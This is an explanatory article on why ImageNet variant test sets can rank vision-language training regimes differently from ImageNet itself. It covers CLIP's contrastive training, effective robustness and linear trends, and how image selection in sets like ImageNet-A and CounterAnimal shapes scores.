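# Why ImageNet variant benchmarks can disagree with ImageNet when comparing training regimes for vision-language models

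## Zero-shot classification, ImageNet and its variants

A vision-language model is a neural network that relates pictures to text. The best-known example is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI introduced in 2021. Researchers usually compare CLIP and its successors on image classification, in which the model receives a photograph and a list of class names and must pick the right one. The standard test is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. Because a model that does well on one set of photographs may do poorly on others, researchers have also built variants, which are test sets that use ImageNet classes but have images collected in other ways. The best-known variants are ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet.

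ImageNet and its variants sometimes rank two models differently or show different gaps between them. A change in training can raise a model's score on one benchmark while leaving its score on another unchanged or lowering it. The reasons include how these models choose a class name and how people selected the test images.

### Contrastive training

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP's two networks together on 400 million images from the internet, each with its accompanying text. An image encoder turns a picture into a vector (a list of numbers), and a text encoder turns a piece of text into a vector of the same length. Each training step takes a batch of N image-text pairs and computes the cosine similarity of every image with every text. Cosine similarity ranges from −1 to 1 and is high when two vectors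 point in nearly the same direction. Training adjusts both encoders to raise the similarities of the N real pairs and lower those of the N² − N mismatched pairs. CLIP's batches held 32,768 pairs, so each image was compared with its own text and 32,767 others.

Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, give the loss in compact form. If sᵢⱼ is the similarity of image i and text j, the penalty for image i is

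−log [ exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) ]

The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the correct text out of all the texts in the batch. The temperature τ, which CLIP learns during training, controls how sharply the probabilities concentrate on the best match. A second term does the same for each text over all the images, and the loss is the average of the two terms.

The task is deliberately easier than predicting each caption word for word, which Radford and colleagues tried first. That model learned to recognise ImageNet classes three times more slowly than a simple baseline that predicted only which words the text contained. Training the baseline with the contrastive objective instead made it another four times as efficient.

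### From class names to a classifier

Contrastive training involves no fixed list of classes. To classify images, the user builds a classifier out of text:

1. Take the names of all the classes in the test set.
2. Put each name into a sentence template, such as "A photo of a {label}."
3. Pass each sentence through the text encoder and keep the resulting vector. With several templates, average the vectors that belong to the same class.
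4. Pass the test image through the image encoder.
5. Compute the cosine similarity between the image vector and each class vector, and answer with the class that has the highest.

The model assigns an image x to the class k that maximises cos(f(x), tₖ), where f is the image encoder and tₖ is the text vector of class k. Zero-shot accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly this way, without training on that task's labelled images.

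Radford and colleagues gained 1.3 percentage points on ImageNet by using the sentence above instead of the bare class name, and another 3.5 points by averaging over 80 templates. Templates help partly because captions in the training data are rarely single words. Bare class names can also be ambiguous: ImageNet has one class for the bird and another for the construction machine, and "crane" fits both. The best CLIP model reached 76.2% on ImageNet without using any of its 1.28 million labelled training photographs, matching the original ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network trained on them.

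"Zero-shot" is a slightly misleading name here. In older usage it meant recognising kinds of object absent from training, whereas Radford and colleagues mean performance on an unseen dataset. CLIP's training data certainly included dogs and teapots. To gather the training pairs, Radford and colleagues searched for texts containing any of 500,000 queries, and they made sure the queries covered WordNet, the lexical database from which ImageNet takes its classes.

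### The parts of a training regime

The CLIP just described is the product of many separate choices. A training regime is everything chosen about how a model is trained, and later comparisons vary one or more of these parts:

- the data, meaning their source, their amount and the rules for filtering them. CLIP's makers took at most 20,000 pairs per query, so that common subjects would not swamp the rest;
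- the objective, which for CLIP is the contrastive loss;
- the schedule, including the length of training, the batch size and the learning rate. CLIP went through its data 32 times, which makes 12.8 billion presentations of an image with its text;
- the image resolution. The largest CLIP transformer had one extra pass through the data at 336 pixels, and this version performed best;
- augmentation, the random alteration of training images. CLIP used only a random square crop;
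- adaptation, which is further training on ImageNet's labelled images. One can fit a linear classifier on top of the image vectors, fine-tune the network's own weights, or tune the prompt, replacing the words of the template with vectors learned from examples.

Adaptation differs from the other parts of a training regime because once a model has trained on ImageNet's labels, its ImageNet score is no longer zero-shot. Architecture and model size are not part of the regime, but they also affect accuracy. Radford and colleagues trained five convolutional networks and three vision transformers (networks that treat an image as a sequence of patches), and these eight models spanned almost two orders of magnitude of compute. A clean comparison of regimes therefore has to use the same architecture and model size.

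### ImageNet

The version of ImageNet in general use comes from an annual recognition contest, and its class list has not changed since 2012. It contains 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images (50 per class) and 100,000 test images (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*). The organisers keep the test labels secret, so in practice researchers test on the validation set. The main ImageNet score is top-1 accuracy, the share of those 50,000 validation images for which the model's first answer is correct.

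The ImageNet team collected candidate images by querying several image search engines with each class's WordNet synonyms, adding translations into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian to find more of them. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then saw each image with a definition of the class and voted on whether the image contained the object. Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 of the test images by hand and found five wrong labels, a precision of 99.7%.

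That figure doesn't show whether one of the other 999 class names would fit an image as well, because the workers were asked only to confirm that an object of the named class was present. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* that 15% to 21% of the validation images show objects from more than one ImageNet class. Some classes are also hard to tell apart even in principle. "Laptop" and "notebook computer" are separate classes, and when Kisel and colleagues ran OpenCLIP, an open-source counterpart of CLIP, on the training images, it labelled 44.6% of the laptops as notebooks and 35.8% as laptops. A zero-shot model is given only the class names, so it can't learn how ImageNet separates such classes.

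The validation images have oddities because the organisers collected them up to three years after the training images. Kisel and colleagues found that 34 of the 50 "planetarium" images show the same building in Buenos Aires. All the "canoe" images show kayaks, although the training set consists mainly of real canoes. The class list is also skewed towards dogs, with breeds making up 120 of the 1,000 classes. So even the main ImageNet score depends on how one particular sample of images was selected and labelled.

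### How the variants differ

Each variant introduces a distribution shift, a systematic difference between two sets of images. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes natural shifts, which come from collecting other images, from synthetic shifts, which come from altering existing images with noise, blur or simulated fog. The variants below all introduce natural shifts but have little else in common.

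| Test set | Images | ImageNet classes | Source of the images | Main change from ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | 50,000 | 1,000 | Flickr and other search engines | (reference) |
| ImageNet-V2 | 10,000 | 1,000 | Flickr, by the original procedure | None intended; somewhat harder in practice |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 200 | Mainly Flickr | Style: paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions |
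| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,000 | 1,000 | Google image search | Style: black-and-white drawings |
| ObjectNet | 50,000, of which 18,574 in shared classes | 113 of its 313 | Workers' own homes | Pose, viewpoint and background |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 200 | iNaturalist, Flickr, DuckDuckGo | Difficulty: photographs that defeated a ResNet-50 |

Unlike the other variants, ImageNet-V2 was meant to have no distribution shift from ImageNet. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested whether years of tuning models against the same validation set had inflated their scores. They again collected images from Flickr, used only those uploaded at about the same time as ImageNet's, and gave Mechanical Turk workers nearly the same task as before. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but the order of the models hardly changed. The better models lost slightly less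 accuracy, the opposite of what overfitting would produce.

Recht and colleagues think the new images are harder, and they tested this explanation. For each image they recorded the selection frequency, the share of workers who picked it out as an example of its class. The standard version of ImageNet-V2 approximates the selection frequencies of the original images, with an average of 0.73 against 0.71. They also made two versions from images that more of the workers had picked. On the version with an average frequency of 0.85, accuracy was only 3.2 points below the original on average, and on the version with 0.93 it was 2.1 points above. All three versions draw on the same pool of correctly labelled photographs, so the choice of selection frequency alone moved accuracy by 14 points. The size of the original drop is also open to dispute. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many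 Faces of Robustness*, cite a re-analysis that reduces it to 3.6 points after correcting for statistical bias in the construction of ImageNet-V2.

Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues built ImageNet-R (R for renditions) from the kinds of images that ImageNet had excluded. ImageNet's instructions to annotators had been "photos only, no painting, no drawings, etc." For ImageNet-R, the team searched Flickr with queries such as "lighthouse cartoon", and with words like "origami", "embroidery", "tattoo" and "video game". Mechanical Turk workers and then graduate students filtered the results. The team wanted to test whether a model recognises an object's shape when its usual surface texture is gone, as people easily do with a line drawing. They chose 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, favouring subjects that people often depict (strawberries more than radiators) and avoiding classes so similar that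 annotators could not have told their renditions apart.

ImageNet-Sketch also changes style, but only to black-and-white sketches, and it covers all 1,000 classes. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019) made it for *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, to test a training method that discourages networks from relying on small patches of colour and texture. They searched Google for "sketch of" followed by the class name, accepted only black-and-white results, and cut about 100 images per class to 50 by hand. If fewer than 50 were usable, they added flipped and rotated copies. ImageNet-R later included these drawings, except for the mirrored duplicates and some faulty images. Because the two sets share images, a gain on both is weaker evidence than gains on two independent sets would be.

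*ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019) uses photographs that vary an object's background, rotation and viewpoint. Photographs on Flickr tend to show a chair upright, from the front and in a room where chairs belong, and a model can exploit these regularities. The team removed them by commissioning new photographs. A phone app gave workers a random combination of household object, room (one of four), rotation (one of 50) and camera angle (one of three). The app described the object in words and, with two exceptions, showed no picture, to avoid steering workers towards a typical example. Almost 6,000 workers submitted 95,824 images, and the team kept 50,000.

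In other ways ObjectNet is easier than ImageNet, since the objects are central and rarely hidden behind anything, but networks trained on ImageNet scored 40 to 45 points lower on it than on ImageNet photographs of the same classes. Barbu and colleagues found gaps of 15 to 20 points between the best and worst settings of each controlled property, and accuracy mostly recovered when they kept only the favourable settings. This is good evidence that pose, viewpoint and background cause the drop. However, only 113 of ObjectNet's 313 classes exist in ImageNet, and *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022) counts 18,574 images in those classes. All of them are objects a worker could pick up and turn around at home, so they include no dog breeds or other animals.

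Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, built ImageNet-A by selecting photographs for their effect on a model rather than by changing a single visible property. They downloaded large numbers of labelled pictures and ran two ResNet-50 networks on ten crops of each. They discarded a picture if either network classified any crop correctly or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. They then limited how often any one confusion could occur, to keep the errors varied, and picked clear images by hand. For dragonflies, they began with 81,413 photographs. The filter left 8,925, the limit on repeated confusions left 1,452, and the hand selection left 80.

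The images left in ImageNet-A after filtering are hard for networks for several reasons, including unusual scenes, misleading textures, and backgrounds that networks associate with something else, such as snow with shovels. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues estimate that people classify about 90% of them correctly. DenseNet-121, which was not used in the filtering, got about 2% right, although ordinary classifiers usually reach 90% or more on normal ImageNet photographs of the same 200 classes. The filter selected images that a ResNet-50 misclassified, so the benchmark is tied to one architecture's failures, and a ResNet-50 scores close to zero by construction.

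### One model, five scores

A single model's accuracy can vary widely across these benchmarks. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that ViT-B/16, a medium-sized CLIP transformer, has a zero-shot accuracy of 66.7% on ImageNet, 60.9% on ImageNet-V2, 47.9% on ImageNet-A, 74.0% on ImageNet-R and 46.1% on ImageNet-Sketch. ImageNet-R covers only 200 classes, and its makers avoided the most confusable ones, so the higher score there doesn't show that CLIP classifies cartoons more accurately than photographs. For this reason, when a variant has fewer classes than ImageNet, Taori and colleagues restrict ImageNet to the same classes before comparing the two. The class list probably also accounts for part of the 28-point gap between ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, which share many drawings.

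Comparing two models on the same test set avoids that problem, and ImageNet and ImageNet-R still disagree. A standard ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet's labels scores about 76% on ImageNet, some nine points above this CLIP model. On ImageNet-R, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues measured a ResNet-50 at 36.1%, less than half of CLIP's 74.0%. This is a reversal, meaning that two test sets rank the same two models in opposite order. The models differ in both architecture and training, so this pair alone does not show which difference caused the reversal.

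## When the ImageNet score predicts the variant scores

The reversal between CLIP and the ResNet-50 is the clearest kind of disagreement. Other score differences are harder to judge, and some only look like disagreements.

If every model scores about 12 points lower on ImageNet-V2 than on ImageNet, the variant is harder, but someone choosing between two models would make the same choice with either test set. The lower scores therefore don't mean that the benchmarks disagree.

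Taori and colleagues describe a less obvious case with two hypothetical models. Model A scores 80% on ImageNet and 75% on a variant, while model B scores 90% and 76%. The order doesn't reverse, but B's lead shrinks from ten points to one. This is probably an off-trend difference, in which the same model leads on both test sets (or the models tie on one), but the gap on the variant differs from what the ImageNet scores predict. Taori and colleagues would call A the more robust model, although B is slightly more accurate on the variant.

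We can call a gap off-trend only if we have a prediction to compare it with. That prediction has to come from how the scores of many other models move together, because two models alone aren't enough to show a trend.

### The linear trend

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions. They counted 78 of the models as standard, meaning they were trained only on ImageNet's training images, without any measure meant to improve robustness. These ranged from AlexNet, from 2012, to the much more accurate EfficientNets of 2019. Most of the other models either used a training method designed for robustness or were trained on far more data.

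Each model becomes a point on a scatter plot, with its ImageNet accuracy on the horizontal axis and its accuracy on the variant on the vertical axis. The points for the standard models fall close to a straight line once both axes use the logit scale, which replaces an accuracy x with

logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x))

The logit of an accuracy is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 76% becomes 1.15 and 90% becomes 2.20. Raw percentages can't follow a sloping straight line indefinitely because they stop at 0 and 100, but logits have no such limits. The logit scale also stretches differences near 0% and 100%. The step from 98% to 99%, which halves the number of errors, is nearly 18 times as long as the step from 50% to 51%.

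The linear trend is the line

logit(predicted variant accuracy) = a + b · logit(ImageNet accuracy)

where a and b are the values that best fit the standard models. Each variant has its own line. ImageNet serves here as the reference test set, the one whose score is held constant when models are compared on a variant. If β(x) is the variant accuracy that the line predicts for a model with ImageNet accuracy x, converted back to a percentage, the model's effective robustness is

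ρ = variant accuracy − β(ImageNet accuracy)

A model on the line has an effective robustness of zero, however many points it loses between the two test sets.

An invented line shows the arithmetic. Suppose that for some variant

logit(variant) = 1.1 · logit(ImageNet) − 0.9

A model with 76% accuracy on ImageNet has a logit of ln(0.76/0.24) = 1.153. The line predicts a variant logit of 1.1 × 1.153 − 0.9 = 0.368, which converts back to an accuracy of 1/(1 + e^(−0.368)) = 0.591, or 59.1%. A drop of about 17 points is therefore expected for this model. If it scored 70% on the variant instead, its effective robustness would be 70 − 59.1 = 10.9 points.

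The same invented line also shows why unequal gains need not be a disagreement:

| ImageNet accuracy | Predicted variant accuracy | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 38.8% | |
| 70% | 50.8% | 12.0 points |
| 80% | 65.1% | 14.3 points |
| 90% | 82.0% | 16.9 points |

Every row lies exactly on the line. Going from 80% to 90% on ImageNet by any ordinary route would add 17 points on this variant, so the same gains from a new training regime would not show that it had made the model especially robust. On a variant that is easier than ImageNet, gains tend to be smaller than on ImageNet, which can make a regime look less robust than it is. Models A and B would both be off this line, with an effective robustness of 9.9 and −6.0 points respectively.

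A model can rise above the line by losing accuracy on ImageNet, so effective robustness alone doesn't show that a model is better. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in variant accuracy compared with the same model without the intervention. The two measures can have opposite signs, as they did for ResNet-50s given adversarial training, which uses images with tiny alterations chosen to fool the network. On a test of whether a classifier stays correct across neighbouring video frames, these models averaged 4.3 points of effective robustness, but their accuracy was 8.5 points below that of an ordinary ResNet-50.

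### How closely models follow the line

For standard models, the ImageNet score predicts the variant scores very well. Taori and colleagues fitted a line relating the two and measured the fit with r², the share of the variation in variant scores that the line accounts for. It was 1.00 (to two decimals) for ImageNet-V2 and 0.95 for ObjectNet. The worst fit among their four main comparisons, 0.83, was for a set of YouTube frames whose categories match ImageNet's poorly. Models with better architectures scored higher on both ImageNet and the variants, and they rarely departed from the line.

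Similarly, training models on between a half and a thirty-second of ImageNet's training images lowered their accuracy on both ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, but the models stayed on the same line. Removing classes from the training set had the same effect.

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, tested this pattern on more kinds of data, with over 3,000 trained models and 100,000 evaluations. They used the probit scale, which is based on the normal distribution and behaves much like the logit scale. From ImageNet to ImageNet-V2, R² was 0.996 across 219 models. Most of their experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs in ten classes, and CIFAR-10.2, a later re-collection of it. In three separate experiments, they varied model size, regularisation and optimiser, tested networks after every pass through the data, and trained on random samples of 1% to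 80% of the training set. R² was 0.99 in each. Nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests, which are not neural networks, also followed the same linear trend.

Training a model for longer, or on more data of the same kind, should therefore move it along the line, so ImageNet and the variant should rank the training regimes the same way. But the evidence comes from models trained on one labelled dataset, so it doesn't show what happens when models learn from captions collected across the web.

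### Why there should be a line at all

Miller and colleagues offer an explanation, based on a simple mathematical setting, for why such different models share a line. Images of two classes are points drawn from two normal distributions in d dimensions, centred on μ and −μ, with standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ separates them with accuracy Φ(θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖)), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. On the probit scale, its accuracy is therefore θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖).

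The distribution shift then moves the centre to αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1 (and β is now just a number), and changes the spread to γσ. Substituting these into the same expression gives

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + (β/γσ) · cos(θ, Δ)

The first term is the same straight line, with slope α/γ, for every classifier. The second term depends on the angle between the classifier's weights and the direction of the shift. When the number of dimensions d is large, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction fixed beforehand. The cosine of the angle between them is then on the order of 1/√d, and the second term nearly vanishes.

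Photographs in 1,000 classes are far more complicated than two round clouds, but the formula still shows when the line should fail. The second term stops being negligible if Δ and θ are related. This can happen when someone chooses the shift with knowledge of the models, or when pre-training data contain information about the shift. ImageNet-A comes close to the first case, since its makers selected images that a network misclassified. CLIP may be an example of the second, since its training images come from all over the web.

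The linear fit between accuracy on the original and shifted images can also fail when the shift changes the shape of the data distribution. Miller and colleagues tested this by adding noise to CIFAR-10 images. R² was 0.44 when the noise was spread equally in all directions and 0.93 when it had the same pattern of correlations as the images.

### Known exceptions

The relation between ImageNet and ImageNet-A accuracy bends sharply at the ImageNet accuracy of the ResNet-50 used to select ImageNet-A's images. Taori and colleagues found that models below that accuracy score close to chance (0.5% with 200 classes) on ImageNet-A. Above it, each additional point on the same ImageNet classes brings at least eight points on ImageNet-A, so they had to fit a separate line on each side of the bend. A small improvement just above the ResNet-50's accuracy can therefore produce a large gain on ImageNet-A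 without any unusual robustness.

Some models trained on much more data also score above the line, though not by much on ImageNet-V2. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes had an effective robustness of 2.1 points there, and networks trained on a billion Instagram images reached 1.5. The amount of data alone doesn't explain this. Of two models trained with JFT-300M, an internal Google collection of 300 million images, one was 1.1 points above the line and the other was 0.23 points below it.

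Departures were much larger on ImageNet-R, up to 29.1 points for models trained with extra data, which may have included drawings and other renditions. DeepAugment, which distorts training images by passing them through a damaged image-processing network, reached 11.2 points on ImageNet-R when combined with a second augmentation method. DeepAugment gave no effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 or ObjectNet. So a training method that improves effective robustness on one variant may not improve it on another.

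Outside ImageNet, Miller and colleagues found one dataset where accuracy on the original data hardly predicted accuracy on the shifted data. Models classify tissue samples as containing a tumour or not, and the shift is a change of hospital. Among models with 95% accuracy on samples from the original hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%.

Pre-training had mixed effects in the same study. After fine-tuning, models pre-trained on ImageNet stayed on the usual trend line for satellite images and CIFAR-10.2, but formed a separate line for wildlife camera photographs. Without any training on CIFAR-10, ImageNet classifiers lost less accuracy from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.2 than the trend predicted, and two zero-shot CLIP models were slightly above the line.

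### CLIP and a ResNet-101 with the same ImageNet score

CLIP scored far above the line on the ImageNet variants. Its developers compared their best zero-shot model, the ViT-L/14 transformer at 336 pixels, with a ResNet-101, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet's labels. The two models have exactly the same main ImageNet score.

| Test set | ResNet-101 | Zero-shot CLIP | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
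| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% | 0 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 64.3% | 70.1% | +5.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2% | 60.2% | +35.0 |
| ObjectNet | 32.6% | 72.3% | +39.7 |
| ImageNet-R | 37.7% | 88.9% | +51.2 |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7% | 77.1% | +74.4 |

CLIP and the ResNet-101 tie on ImageNet, so their differences on the variants are departures from the trend, not reversals of the ImageNet ranking. The ResNet-101 is a standard model of the kind that defines the trend, so the last column roughly estimates CLIP's effective robustness on each variant. On ImageNet-V2, that estimate is more than twice the largest gain from extra data mentioned above.

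The percentage scale also doesn't explain why the differences are so unequal, because they remain unequal on the logit scale. There the gap is 0.26 on ImageNet-V2, 1.50 on ImageNet-Sketch and 2.58 on ImageNet-R. It is smallest on ImageNet-V2, which was meant to reproduce ImageNet. The ImageNet-A figure deserves the least weight, since the ResNet-101 is a deeper version of the network used to select that variant's images.

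The comparison shows that models with equal ImageNet scores can have very different variant scores, but it doesn't identify the cause. The two models differ in architecture, resolution, training data and objective, and only the ResNet-101 was trained on ImageNet's labels. Architecture is an unlikely explanation, because all the zero-shot CLIP models, including the convolutional ones, were far above the trend. The other differences remain possible causes. CLIP's makers cautioned that the result doesn't prove that training on ImageNet labels makes models fragile, although most of CLIP's advantage disappeared when they fitted a classifier to those labels. An ImageNet score also arguably doesn't mean the same thing for a model trained on ImageNet as for one that wasn't.

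### Comparisons in which the test sets agree

ImageNet accuracy can predict accuracy on the variants even when training regimes differ. In *Revisiting Weakly Supervised Pre-Training of Visual Perception Models*, Singh, Gustafson and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict the hashtags on 3.6 billion Instagram images, then fine-tuned them on ImageNet. They compared these networks with models trained on ImageNet alone, on a larger version of it with about 21,000 classes, or on Google's JFT collections. They concluded that ImageNet accuracy appeared to be a good predictor of accuracy on the other test sets "across models and training regimes".

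Their figures largely support this. Three models had an ImageNet accuracy of 85.2% or 85.3%. One was trained on ImageNet alone, one was pre-trained on the larger ImageNet, and one was pre-trained on Instagram. They scored between 74.8% and 75.7% on ImageNet-V2 and between 53.3% and 56.6% on ObjectNet. The 3.3-point spread on ObjectNet is small compared with the 39.7-point gap between CLIP and the ResNet-101.

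The models in this comparison differed in pre-training data, architecture and resolution, but all were trained on ImageNet's labelled images before the test. Singh and colleagues tested them only on ImageNet-V2, ObjectNet and a relabelled version of the ImageNet validation images, so their result doesn't cover drawings, other renditions or ImageNet-A.

The agreement was weaker when the same study tested the models without fine-tuning. The largest Instagram model scored 75.3% on ImageNet, against 76.2% for CLIP's ViT-L/14. The Instagram model was slightly ahead on ImageNet-V2, with 71.1% against 70.1%, but CLIP led by eight points on ObjectNet. Singh and colleagues call these system-level comparisons, because the two models differ in too many ways to attribute the results to any single difference.

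Part of the difference may arise after training. For the Instagram models, Singh and colleagues used the unlabelled test images to spread predictions evenly over the classes, and they changed how hashtag scores were combined. For a medium-sized network, these steps raised ImageNet accuracy from 62.2% to 73.6% but lowered ObjectNet accuracy from 59.1% to 49.9%, with no change to the network's weights. The largest network gained on both test sets, so the effect isn't general, but the medium-sized network shows that the two scores can move in opposite directions without any change in what a model has learned.

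A more tightly controlled case comes from Chung, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *CLIP-RD*, who studied distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". An earlier method, CLIP-KD, trains the student to match the teacher's vectors and its pattern of similarities between images and texts. CLIP-RD adds loss terms that also compare the student's vectors with the teacher's across a whole batch. The main experiment used a ViT-L/14 teacher and a ViT-B/16 student:

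| Student's training | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 35.5% | 31.1% | 46.8% | 24.5% |
| CLIP-KD | 55.4% | 48.3% | 69.8% | 43.5% |
| CLIP-RD | 57.2% | 49.4% | 71.8% | 44.8% |

The student scored 1.8 points higher on ImageNet when trained with CLIP-RD instead of CLIP-KD, and between 1.1 and 2.0 points higher on the variants. Chung and colleagues repeated the comparison with nine other teacher-student pairs. ImageNet accuracy rose in all ten pairs, and 29 of the 30 variant scores rose too. The remaining score, for a ResNet-18 on ImageNet-V2, stayed at 31.9%.

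In each comparison, CLIP-KD and CLIP-RD used the same teacher, student architecture and 9.4 million image-text pairs, with 32 passes through the data, and differed only in the loss. The gains are unequal, but without a trend line fitted to similar models, we have no reason to call any of them off-trend. Chung and colleagues did not test the models on ImageNet-A or ObjectNet.

The much larger step from no teacher to CLIP-KD also raised all four scores, by 17 to 23 points. It changed more than just the loss, because the teacher had been trained on 400 million image-text pairs that were not in the student's training data.

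## How test-set selection, class lists, prompts and sample size affect scores

Part of the difference between two models' scores can come from the test rather than from what the models learned. Scores depend on which images the test set's builders keep, which class names its users offer, and how they word those names. Even with those choices fixed, a few thousand images give only an estimate of a model's accuracy.

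### Selection in ImageNet-A

ImageNet-A is the clearest case. The two ResNet-50s that filtered its photographs had both learned from ImageNet's labels. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned one of the networks on the 200 chosen classes, and for the other they simply ignored the outputs for the remaining 800. The argument that this selection distorts comparisons between models has four steps:

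1. A photograph could enter ImageNet-A only if both ResNet-50s got it wrong.
2. Some of these photographs are hard for any network, but others only expose weaknesses particular to ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet.
3. A model with the same weaknesses gets nearly all the photographs wrong. A model with different weaknesses gets many of them right, even if it is no better on photographs in general.
4. An ImageNet-A score therefore depends partly on how closely a model's mistakes resemble those of a ResNet-50.

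A short formula makes the dependence exact. If the test set consists of all the photographs in some pool that the filter model gets wrong, another model's accuracy on it is

1 − P(both models wrong) / P(filter model wrong)

where the probabilities refer to the whole pool. Suppose the filter model and two other models, P and Q, are each wrong on 10% of the pool. P shares most of the filter's mistakes, so both are wrong on 8% of the pool, and P scores 1 − 8/10 = 20% on the filtered set. Q shares fewer, with an overlap of 4%, and scores 60%. P and Q are equally accurate on the pool, but the filtered set puts them 40 points apart.

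The step that needs evidence is the second one. The mistakes are not accidents of one training run, since Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues trained a new ResNet-50 from scratch and it scored only 2.2%. They also measured how much various changes to the network or its training helped:

| Network | ImageNet-A accuracy |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50, newly trained | 2.2% |
| ResNet-152 (the same design with more layers) | 6.1% |
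| ResNet-50 with CutMix (pastes parts of images into others) | 7.3% |
| ResNet-50 pre-trained on about 14 million labelled images | 11.4% |
| Res2Net-50 (a ResNet with redesigned blocks) | 14.6% |
| DeiT-small (a vision transformer) | 19.0% |
| DeiT-base (a larger vision transformer) | 28.2% |

Redesigning the network's blocks helped more than giving it ten times as much labelled data. That fits the selection argument, because a network built differently from a ResNet-50 probably makes different mistakes. But some of these networks are better classifiers in general, so we can't separate the two explanations using this table. All the scores are low, which shows that networks trained on ImageNet share many mistakes, whatever their architecture.

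### The objection that the images are simply hard

A model's ImageNet-A score also depends unusually strongly on how good the model already is. In *Scaling (Down) CLIP*, Li, Xie and Cubuk (2024) trained CLIP models with vision transformers of several sizes on between 10 million and 3.4 billion image-text pairs. Accuracy on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet rose almost linearly with ImageNet accuracy, but ImageNet-A accuracy barely increased while ImageNet accuracy was below 50%, and then climbed quickly.

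If a better training regime raises a small model's ImageNet accuracy from 35% to 45%, its ImageNet-A accuracy may barely improve, whereas the same ten-point gain on ImageNet could come with a large gain on ImageNet-A for a stronger model.

Li and colleagues attribute the curve to harder test images rather than to selection, and arithmetic partly supports them. On a percentage scale, any sufficiently hard test set produces a curve like this, even if its scores follow a straight line on the logit scale. Take an invented line:

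logit(variant) = 1.5 · logit(ImageNet) − 2.5

It predicts a variant accuracy of 2% when ImageNet accuracy is 30%, 8% at 50%, 23% at 70% and 40% at 80%. The curve for CLIP models is therefore weak evidence of selection.

Taori and colleagues conclude that the bend they found for ImageNet-trained models is mostly an artifact of the filtering. Difficulty alone doesn't explain the bend, because it occurs at the accuracy of the ResNet-50 used for filtering and remains on the logit scale. They also cite a precedent in language research. When Swag, a filtered test of common-sense inference, came out, the best model scored 59% and a human expert 85%. Two months later, a new kind of language model, BERT, scored 86%.

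People's estimated accuracy of 90% also counts against the objection, because it suggests that blur or ambiguity isn't what makes the images hard. They are hard for many networks, as Li and colleagues' explanation requires, but especially hard for networks that resemble the filter. Both explanations can be true, and the ImageNet-A score alone doesn't show how much each contributes.

### A test set selected with CLIP

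If the choice of filter model matters, selecting images on which CLIP fails should put CLIP at a disadvantage. Wang, Lin and colleagues built such a test set, CounterAnimal, in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (2024). They downloaded animal photographs from iNaturalist, a site for wildlife observations, and labelled the background of each by hand. They kept the classes in which one CLIP model's accuracy varied by more than five percentage points between backgrounds. In each class, photographs with the model's best background formed the easy group, and those with its worst background formed the hard group. For polar bears, the model's accuracy was 97.6% on snow and 70.9% on grass.

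The finished set has 45 classes, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs. The table compares four models that all use a ViT-B/32 image encoder. LAION-400M and LAION-2B are public collections of image-text pairs from the web.

| Training data | Easy group | Hard group | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M (the model used for selection) | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 points |
| LAION-2B | 72.9% | 48.7% | 24.2 points |
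| OpenAI's image-text pairs | 69.1% | 45.6% | 23.5 points |
| ImageNet's labelled images | 79.8% | 64.4% | 15.5 points |

The model used to select the images has the largest drop, partly because of that selection. The other two CLIP models were not used in the selection but still lost about 24 points, so they seem to share many of its weaknesses. The ImageNet-trained model lost the least. On ImageNet-A, by contrast, the best CLIP model scored 74 points higher than an ImageNet-trained ResNet-101 with the same ImageNet score.

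CounterAnimal doesn't prove that ImageNet training makes models more robust. The ImageNet-trained model had learned from labelled photographs of these same animal classes, and more accurate models tend to have smaller drops. Some stronger CLIP models did as well as comparable ImageNet-trained ones. A ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp, a more carefully filtered dataset, lost 9.4 points, while an ImageNet-trained ViT-L/16 lost 11.1.

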